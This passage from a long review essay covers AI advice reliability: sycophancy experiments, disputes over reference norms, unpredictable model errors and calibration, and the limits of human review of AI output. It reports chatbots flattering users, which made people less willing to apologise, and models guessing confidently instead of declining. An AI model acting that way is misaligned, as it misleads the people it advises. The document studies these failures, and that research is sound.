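The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, where agreeable replies made participants feel 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. In letters to the other person, 50% of those with an agreeable adviser apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with a critical one. Neither a friendly tone nor being told that the reply came from an AI changed these judgements. Participants also rated the agreeable replies as better, trusted them more and were more willing to return for advice. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little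 commercial reason to reduce sycophancy.

These experiments had no neutral adviser and no group that received no advice, so they show that agreement and criticism have different effects, but not how much of the difference comes from each. The critical reply may have made people more apologetic than they would have been without advice.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, May 2026) is a follow-up that includes the missing comparisons. In this three-week study of 1,364 people, some discussed personal matters every other day with an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, and the rest used no chatbot. Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7) and had a weaker preference for asking friends and family,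 rather than the chatbot, for advice. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The agreeable group did not spend less time with other people.

In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests that part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the critical replies. The two studies measured different things, so their results do not directly contradict each other. Cheng and Lee worked on both.

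*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared AI advice with no advice and found a more favourable result. Its 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the two sides to move apart.

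Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments. A version of the model instructed to be even more sycophantic did less to bring people closer together, but it still left them no further apart than no advice did. Users also found that version less useful and less enjoyable, which counts against the idea that the market will reward ever more flattery.

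That result probably doesn't carry over to quarrels. A chatbot discussing an investment can supply facts the user lacks, but in a quarrel it usually has only the user's account. The most useful thing it could add is the other person's point of view, and sycophantic replies mentioned that less often in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. So AI advice may improve many ordinary decisions but still make some people slower to apologise.

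### Whose norms?

People also disagree about norms, so a model's answer in any of these studies is an error only relative to a reference group, the people whose judgement counts as correct. The groups differ a great deal: a sample of Americans balanced by age, gender, education and politics; young, mostly student respondents in 90 societies; and the users of a Reddit forum.

The choice affects the results. In the Reddit posts, the human rate of siding with the writer is zero because the researchers selected posts with a verdict against the writer. Individual readers must have disagreed with some of those verdicts, so an ordinary person would not score zero. Cheng and colleagues say their findings hold when they use judgements from paid online workers instead, but those judgements probably reflect American norms too.

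In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) openly use a radio panel as their reference group. They took 3,023 dilemmas from a long-running Danish programme in which the panel, usually three guests, advises listeners, and measured how often models gave the same advice. Agreement was higher on some topics, such as conflicts with neighbours, than on others, and a fairly small Mistral model agreed with the panel more than GPT-5 did. That doesn't necessarily mean the Mistral model gives better advice. The researchers acknowledge that guests on a public broadcast may avoid controversial opinions and that the panel does not fully represent Danish norms.

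A test of whether a model knows a group's norms also has to specify the period. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), who ran the survey of 90 societies, found in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* that norms have loosened over time. A model trained on decades of text could therefore mistake an older norm for the current one.

Even a well-chosen group's views don't determine what good advice is. If most people in a place think a wife should put up with an insult, a model that predicts this has described the norm correctly, but it would be a poor adviser if it simply passed the norm on. The model should report the norm when someone asks what the neighbours will think, but a person who asks what to do may need a reason to depart from it.

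Disagreement about norms doesn't excuse every failure. If a model tells the mother to keep her evenings free and tells her child to insist on dinner, its advice depends on who asked, and no reference group's norms would make both answers right.

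## Why are the errors hard to predict?

Errors are hard to predict because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries, and a small change in a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Models also struggle with different things than people do. Users tend to judge a model as they would a person, from a few answers and from how confident it sounds, and this often misleads them. Software that rates what each question demands predicts errors considerably better, but published tests of it cover older models.

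### Repeated questions and similar questions

A model's output is partly random because the software that runs it usually draws each word according to the model's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one. In 2023, *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* found that all three early models it tested gave unstable answers to repeated prompts. Scores on *Humanity's First Exam* showed that the best current models are much steadier. A user can detect any remaining randomness by asking the same question again.

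Asking a model the same question again doesn't reveal whether it would also fail a slightly different one. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 541 groups of ten "cousin prompts", which ask for much the same thing. For example, one prompt asks for a blog post of at least 400 words about sleep, and a cousin asks for around 450. A program checks whether each response follows the instruction, and a model passes a group only if all ten responses do.

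GPT-5 followed 95.9% of the original instructions but passed about 78% of the groups, a relative drop of 18.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 54.7%. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would pass only 66% of the groups, so the errors must have clustered in some groups. Some of the cousins are also harder than the originals, since "around 450 words" allows a narrower range of lengths than "at least 400".

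A smaller experiment on Qwen3-8B comes closer to isolating the effect of a trivial change. Raising the word limit from "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many responses fail. A user who had seen the model keep to 600 words would have no reason to expect it to fail at 610.

### Easy for people, hard for models

Difficulty concordance is the degree to which a model errs more on questions that people find harder. Suppose ten questions run from easiest to hardest. A model that gets the first six right and the last four wrong has perfect concordance, and a user can rely on it up to the sixth question. Another model might get the same score but miss the first and third questions, so a user can't be sure of its answers to even the easiest questions.

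Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, measured concordance in 32 models released from 2020 to 2023: ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from the research project BigScience. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities near other cities, answered science questions and reformatted information. The researchers rated each question from 0 to 100 by how often people expected an average person to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" into a word, for example, rated 18. They worded each question 15 ways and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, incorrect and avoidant, which covered refusals, evasions and output that wasn't an answer.

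Models made more errors on questions that are harder for humans, but the researchers found almost no level of difficulty at which errors became unlikely. No LLaMA model got 60% right even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones.

The later models also avoided fewer questions. Avoidance almost disappeared in GPT-4, and wrong answers replaced much of it. The researchers tracked this change with a simple fraction:

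share of failures that are wrong answers = incorrect / (incorrect + avoidant)

This share was much higher in models trained to follow instructions than in the base models. Much of the base models' avoidance was irrelevant text rather than caution, but a user can see at once that such text is useless, whereas a plausible wrong answer shows no sign of being wrong. As the questions got harder, avoidance rarely increased as fast as errors did.

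Rephrasing a question made less difference to the later models, although their answers to some questions still depended on the wording. Zhou and colleagues describe a user who gets a wrong answer to "Add 3913 and 92" and the right one to "3913 + 92 =".

The study included no reasoning models, so its results were already becoming out of date when they appeared. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), a collection of expert reactions, Pablo Haya Coll reported that OpenAI's o1-preview did significantly better on the published examples that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner added that anagrams and long sums are unusually hard for language models, and that few people use the models for these tasks. Newer models make far fewer errors on easy questions, so the claim in the 2024 study's title describes the models of 2026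 poorly.

How hard people find a task can still mislead users about how well a model will do it, especially when they compare different kinds of task. In *Humanity's First Exam*, models tended to do worse on the skills that people found easier. The two findings are compatible because long sums are harder than short ones for both people and models, which makes human difficulty a reasonable guide within addition. But it is a bad guide to whether a model that can do long sums can also count the mugs in a photograph.

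### From one success to the next

Nobody can try a model on every question, so people see a few answers and guess how it will do on the rest. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this pattern of inference the human generalisation function. They argue that a model's usefulness depends on this function, because people use it to choose which questions to give the model.

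They illustrate the point with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler calculus of one variable. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of these three kinds. The user works out what the first model can do, gives it only the arithmetic, and gets ten right answers. The second model's multivariable calculus impresses the user enough to give it all thirty questions, and it gets ten of them wrong. The second model is more capable, but a third of its answers are wrong. Whether that is worse for the user depends on the stakes, since the user also gets ten more right answers.

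To learn how people generalise, the researchers asked them to estimate the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had done on a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. When they did, the changes followed a pattern that a small language model trained on the judgements could predict fairly well. According to its predictions, people were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer (46%) than after a right one (32%).

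Failing an easy question, such as one about colours, was especially likely to lower expectations for a hard one about chemistry. That inference makes sense when judging people, since hardly anyone who knows advanced chemistry gets colours wrong. It works less well for a language model, whose abilities are more uneven. In a 2023 field experiment with consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary of those abilities a "jagged technological frontier".

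Llama 2 70B correctly answered an economics question about spending and saving. This made people more confident that it would solve a short arithmetic problem, but it got that problem wrong. It also worked out which position a footballer was playing after a series of swaps, then failed a nearly identical question about another player.

Vafa and colleagues then compared eight models with people's expectations. For each question they calculated:

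score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong, and b is the probability people assign to the model being right. A larger α puts more weight on errors and represents a more cautious user. The user relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α), which is 50% when α = 1 and 99% when α = 99.

GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold and lowest at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that a more capable model can do worse when errors are serious, because people trust it too much. The evidence for this is weak, since the scaled scores at the 99% threshold ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for the small model Alpaca 7B. Scores at that threshold depend almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so they roughly measure how much people doubted those answers. People would have given GPT-4 slightly more than a 60% chance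 of being right on them, and the small models nearly the same chance. The scores also rely on predicted beliefs rather than on people who had used these models. The result better supports the weaker conclusion that people were too optimistic about all eight models' wrong answers.

### How sure the model is, and how sure its users are

Users could cope with unpredictable errors if each answer came with a reliable estimate of how likely it is to be correct. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 answers, each with 80% confidence, about 80 of them will be correct.

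Even if a model is well calibrated, a user may not be able to tell which of its answers are wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 100 questions and get 80 right.

| | Stated confidence | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| Model B, when sure | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| Model B, when unsure | 20% | 20 | 4 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. But a user of model B who checks only the 20 unsure answers will find 16 of the 20 errors, while a user of model A cannot tell which answers to check first. Researchers call this second quality "discrimination" and often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Model A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and model B scores 0.875.

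Real confidence signals usually do worse than model B. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) cites an average AUROC of 0.79 for a method that measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. It also gives an example of weak discrimination, in which a model with a well-calibrated signal gets 25% of its answers wrong. To reduce the error rate to 5% by withholding the least certain answers, a developer has to discard more than half of the correct ones too. Out of 100 answers, that would leave about 37 correct ones and two wrong ones.

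Users also seldom see the model's internal confidence, only its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well the prose conveys that confidence in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They recorded the probability that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o assigned to its own answer, then showed people the question and the model's explanation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In an invented example from the paper, the model assigns its answer a probability of 46%, but a person who reads the fluent explanation estimates 95%.

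In experiments with 301 people, participants tended to overestimate the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations. They were also worse than the models' own probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

Part of the overestimate may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to better performance would have guessed too high. But this can't explain the effect of length, or the trouble people had telling right answers from wrong ones.

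Both gaps narrowed when the explanations opened with wording that matched the model's internal probability, such as an admission of doubt when that probability was low. This remedy works only if the internal probability reflects how likely the answer is to be correct, and Zhou and colleagues noted in 2024 that training on human ratings can weaken this calibration.

### Guessing instead of declining

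A model that declines to answer when it doesn't know makes its failure obvious to the user. Leading models differ greatly in how often they do this. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from October, gave rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

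The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which makes it easy to misread. The denominator leaves out every question the model answered correctly, so the figure does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra got 59% of all the questions wrong. The rate describes how a model behaves when it fails to answer correctly, much like the fraction Zhou and colleagues used in 2024.

A low guessing rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the answers a user receives are more reliable. Imagine two models that are each asked 1,000 questions. The first gets 800 right, guesses on 59% of the other 200, and declines the rest, so it gives 118 wrong answers. The second gets 300 right, guesses on 11% of the other 700, and declines the rest, so it gives 77 wrong answers. The second model gives fewer wrong answers, but they make up 20% of all its answers, compared with 13% for the first, because it gets far fewer questions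 right. The guessing rate also doesn't show how many questions a cautious model declined but would have got right.

### Rating what a question demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) shows that errors are more predictable than these findings suggest. Its method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), replaces a single idea of difficulty with 18 separate demands. Some of the researchers also worked on the 2024 study.

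Eleven of the demands are abilities such as attention, logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds. Five are areas of knowledge, including everyday knowledge. The last two are how unusual the question is and how long it takes to complete. GPT-4o follows written instructions to rate each demand from 0 (none) to 5 or more. Its ratings closely matched those that five people agreed on for a sample of questions.

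The same scales describe models' abilities. The researchers tested 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. For each of the 18 demands, they found the level at which a model succeeded about half the time on questions where no other demand was higher. These 18 levels form the model's ability profile.

The table compares one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, with a typical question from the primary-school maths test GSM8K.

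| Demand | Model's ability | Level the question requires |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative reasoning | 4.5 | 2 |
| Logical reasoning | 4.3 | 1 |
| Inductive reasoning | 4.2 | 0 |

The model's abilities are far above what the question requires, and the question's other demands are also low, so the model should succeed. It got 90.5% of the GSM8K questions right. If its quantitative ability fell to 3, it would still do nearly as well, but if it fell to 1, its score would drop sharply.

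A typical question from OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, has demands of about 4 and sometimes 5. Such a question makes several high demands at once, which can explain why the model got only 13.3% right despite having an even chance at around these levels. If the model had an independent 50% chance of meeting each of three demands, it would meet all three only 12.5% of the time. This calculation is rough, but it shows how a moderate rise in several demands can sharply reduce accuracy.

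Profiles can also explain failures that a single measure of difficulty would miss. The same model got 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, slightly below its 61.8% on an easier set of olympiad problems. GPQA requires less reasoning than those problems but more knowledge of natural and applied sciences.

To predict whether a model would answer each question correctly, the researchers trained a simple program for each model on the question ratings and the model's past results. Averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the accurate ones, the program's AUROC was 0.84 for new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks and 0.75 for new benchmarks. Using a model's average score to predict every answer would give 0.5. The program's predicted probabilities were well calibrated, with an average error of about two percentage points on new tasks and four on new benchmarks.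 A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions matched the program on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks. That number seems to be the AUROC of 0.882 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which isn't a percentage of correct predictions. On new tasks, the AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.852. This is a good result and better than most confidence signals, but the program would still fail to flag many errors.

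The method is less certain to predict the rare failures of today's best models on easy questions. The most accurate model in the study, OpenAI's o1, got 84.3% right, so the program had plenty of errors to learn from. According to an earlier version of the paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models on new benchmarks, more than for most other models. The ratings also cover only text, whereas most of the errors in *Humanity's First Exam* involved pictures.

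Social reasoning is another weak area. The results for modelling other minds come from only about 300 questions. As a rule of thumb, the researchers set the levels so that about one person in ten could answer a question at level 2, one in a hundred at level 3 and one in a thousand at level 4. Yet they suggest that the Sally-Anne story, which most adults find easy, may be at level 4. The ratings can still help to predict errors if GPT-4o applies them consistently, but users can't judge from them how hard people would find a social question.

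### Teaching people where a model fails

Few users will rate a question on 18 scales before asking it. A simpler approach is to teach them which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. Mozannar and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023 and found that people who had learned the model's weaknesses did no better at answering exam questions with its help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

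Some of the errors follow patterns that could be taught, so a lack of patterns doesn't seem to fully explain why they are hard to predict. In both of their datasets, the researchers found topics on which a model got at least one question in three wrong. On a set of school maths problems, five such topics accounted for 37.6% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's errors.

A likelier reason is that the lessons were inaccurate. Mozannar and colleagues used software to group similar questions and describe what the failures had in common. Stringham and colleagues compared the descriptions from several methods with already known weak topics, and rated the match from 1 to 5. Mozannar and colleagues' 2023 method never averaged more than 3.25. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common did better in many comparisons, with averages of up to 4.5.

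The 2023 experiment may also have measured the wrong thing. A person can learn that the model is bad at statistics and still get the statistics question wrong, because they don't know the answer either. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people, before and after a lesson, only whether they would use the model for each question. Eighteen got better at anticipating its errors, and the average improvement was large.

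That is encouraging, but the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and they saw the same 20 questions both times. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the questions twice. After the lesson, accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. Participants seem to have matched the questions on those last two topics to descriptions that didn't clearly fit.

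Better models may have fewer error patterns that users can be taught. On the same school maths problems, GPT-4o had only one weak topic, which accounted for 11.2% of its errors. The errors of a model like GPT-6.2 Astra may be too rare and too narrow to form a topic. Users would also need a new lesson whenever a developer replaced the model.

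## Do people catch a model's errors when they check its work?

People catch some of a model's errors, but they accept many wrong answers and overrule some right ones. In experiments, a person with an AI system usually does better than a person alone. But the pair does worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone, so a human check on a strong system can lower accuracy. The best-known medical trials tested models from 2023 and 2024, which are much weaker than those of late 2026.

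### Accepting too much and overruling too much

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. If a benefits office uses software to flag suspicious claims, a clerk who rejects an honest claim because the software flagged it makes an error of commission, and one who misses a fraudulent claim because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

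The opposite mistake is to overrule a correct output, for example because the reviewer distrusts the software. Researchers call this underreliance or algorithm aversion.

A reviewer who catches most of a model's errors may still do little good if they also overturn correct decisions. Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. A reviewer catches 60% of these, leaving 80, but also wrongly overturns 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, adding 98 new errors. The total falls only from 200 to 178.

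In general, if e is the model's error rate, c the share of errors the reviewer catches and w the share of correct decisions the reviewer overturns, then:

error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

Review reduces the number of errors only if e is greater than w / (c + w). For this reviewer the threshold is 0.01 / 0.61, or about 1.6%. The table shows how the same reviewer changes the number of errors for models of different quality.

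| Model's error rate | Errors before review | Errors missed | Correct decisions overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 90 | 490 |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 98 | 178 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 99 | 139 |

The reviewer halves the worst model's errors but adds to the best model's. Trying harder to find mistakes may not help. A more suspicious reviewer who catches 90% of errors but overturns 5% of correct decisions would turn 200 errors into 510.

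The calculation weights all errors equally, but often they aren't equally harmful. If each of the model's errors does three times as much harm as wrongly overturning a correct answer, the first reviewer reduces the number of errors by only 11% but the total harm by 44%. Whether review is worthwhile therefore depends on which errors the reviewer catches as well as how many.

### People and AI together, compared with either alone

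The numbers in that example are invented, but many experiments have measured how well people do alone, how well an AI system does alone, and how well the two do together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the system's output and then made the final decision, which is roughly what a human reviewer does.

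The experiments used different measures, so the researchers converted each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. A g of 0.5 means one group scored half a standard deviation higher than the other.

In October 2026 the same researchers published an update limited to generative AI, which includes language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*). They used an almost entirely new set of studies and got much the same result.

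| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI | 420 papers on generative AI |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of +0.53 means a typical person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it, which is a substantial benefit. The negative numbers mean the person and AI together still did worse than the better of the two working alone. The margins of error overlap, so there is no good evidence that the shortfall has grown since 2024.

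Beating the better of the two is a demanding standard, because an organisation may not know in advance which one is better. For human oversight, it is more relevant to compare the combination with the AI system alone. In the 2024 analysis, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the system outperformed people. When people outperformed the system, the combination beat both, with a gain of 0.46 over people alone.

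Both analyses combine very different tasks, and results varied widely between experiments, so the averages are a poor guide to what would happen in any particular hospital or office. The 2026 version also relied on AI agents for searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. It includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to be published long after the models they cover were released.

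### Doctors with GPT-4

A trial with doctors is the best-known example of a person and a model doing worse than the model alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, and the rest had only their usual resources. The trial took place in November and December 2023, so GPT-4 is now about three years behind the best models.

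Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings that supported or opposed each one, the final diagnosis, and sensible next steps, so the score reflects more than the share of correct diagnoses. This scoring may favor a model that fills in every part of the answer thoroughly over a doctor with limited time. The 92% also comes from only three runs through the six cases.

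The two-point difference between the groups of doctors has a margin of error from −4 to +8. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that this range rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. It adds that the trial did not test why the doctors failed to match the model. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked poor questions. Goh and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because they had refined the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, while each doctor had to improvise. About a third of the doctors given the model had used one no more than once before.

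These doctors consulted a model rather than checking its finished work, so the trial is only indirect evidence of how well people review a model's answers. Doctors given GPT-4's full answer and asked to correct it might have scored much higher.

A second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, found a clear benefit from the same model. In that trial, 92 physicians described how they would manage patients in five cases with no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored at least six points higher on average. The two results are compatible, because the benefit probably depends on the task, and the first trial's margin of error includes a gain of that size.

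Goh and colleagues warn against concluding that a model should diagnose patients without a doctor. Doctors had selected and summarised the facts in every case, so GPT-4 never had to interview a patient or decide what was relevant.

### The public with a chatbot

People without medical training have to do that part themselves when they ask a chatbot about their symptoms. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well they manage. Each of the 1,298 participants, all UK residents, imagined being the patient in one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache. They chose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever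 they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave them the full scenario, the models on average named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

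The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those.

The larger loss came afterwards, when people had to decide which suggestions to accept. A model suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of them were correct. The participants' final lists were shorter, averaging 1.3 conditions, but hardly more accurate, with 39% correct. One participant said they accepted the advice because "the AI seemed pretty confident", the same cue that misled people in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

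The models also made mistakes that a layperson could hardly have noticed. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The participants were not ill, and someone with a frightening headache might describe it more carefully or be too distressed to do so. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and none of the three models was a reasoning model. A newer model would probably help by asking for missing symptoms more often and making fewer wrong suggestions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score better but consider it unclear whether users will benefit.

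They also found that a developer can't answer this question by simulating users. A language model playing the patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and its results for each scenario did not predict real people's results.

### Does working with AI erode the skill to check it?

A reviewer must be able to do the task, or at least recognise when someone has done it badly. Experts can do this now, but they might lose some of that ability if a machine does most of the examining for them.

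Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found the first sign of this in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish clinics introduced it in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

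The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had been in practice for an average of nearly 28 years. For comparison, a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that the software raised detection by about eight points while it was on.

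The study compares two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have caused the drop. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the chance of finding an adenoma, and more of them were men, which raises it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for both, but they could not adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), a collection of expert reactions, Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The study had no comparison group of similar clinics that never introduced the software, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

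Even if the software caused the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose it in three months, and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may search less actively on days when no box appears. The result for the patient is the same, but a change in habit should be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

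A Norwegian trial from June 2026 fits that explanation. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

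| | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group. The trial was large enough that it would probably have detected a drop as big as the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients at the time, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped.

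The two studies also measured different things. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones. The drop in the Polish study may have been largely in less serious growths, because the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change. In the Norwegian trial, three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors who are still learning would also normally improve over two years, which could hide a loss of skill. The studies make a lasting loss of skill look less likely, but they don't rule out that experts look less carefully while AI is part of their routine. That possibility matters more for oversight, because a reviewer works alongside the system every day.

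### A false sense of security

If people are unreliable reviewers, a rule that requires human review may do harm by making a bad system look safe. Ben Green makes this argument about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms and found that they depend on people being able to do so, without evidence that people can. Research on automation bias and harmful overrides suggests that people often can't.

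According to Green, the policies then legitimise systems that officials should have rejected. An agency that wants to use a flawed algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the person who has the final say. In the Loomis case, for example, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, on the understanding that they could use their discretion. That discretion is a weak safeguard if judges can't tell which scores are wrong.

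Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who check an algorithm's output. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed the detectives' work. Green instead wants agencies to have to show, before they use an algorithm, that it is suitable and that the proposed oversight works.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the system and its makers. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the person who faced possible manslaughter charges was the safety driver, whose job was to watch the car drive and take over in an emergency.

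Elish's most detailed example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, and the tank the operators relied on gave a misleading reading. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Managers had also ignored filters that kept clogging, but a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

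The operators made the accident worse by overruling a system that was right. Elish accepts this, but objects to treating their mistake as the whole explanation when other people had decided what the operators could see. These cases show that the wrong person can be blamed, but Elish chose them to illustrate the idea, so they don't show how often it happens.

Fear of blame can also make review less effective. Allan Tucker, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, says that a doctor who overrules an AI system and turns out to be wrong will have to defend the decision, so agreeing may seem safer. A reviewer in that position has a reason to approve almost everything. Making reviewers answer for every error they miss could instead lead them to overturn too many correct decisions.

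### When people and AI do better together

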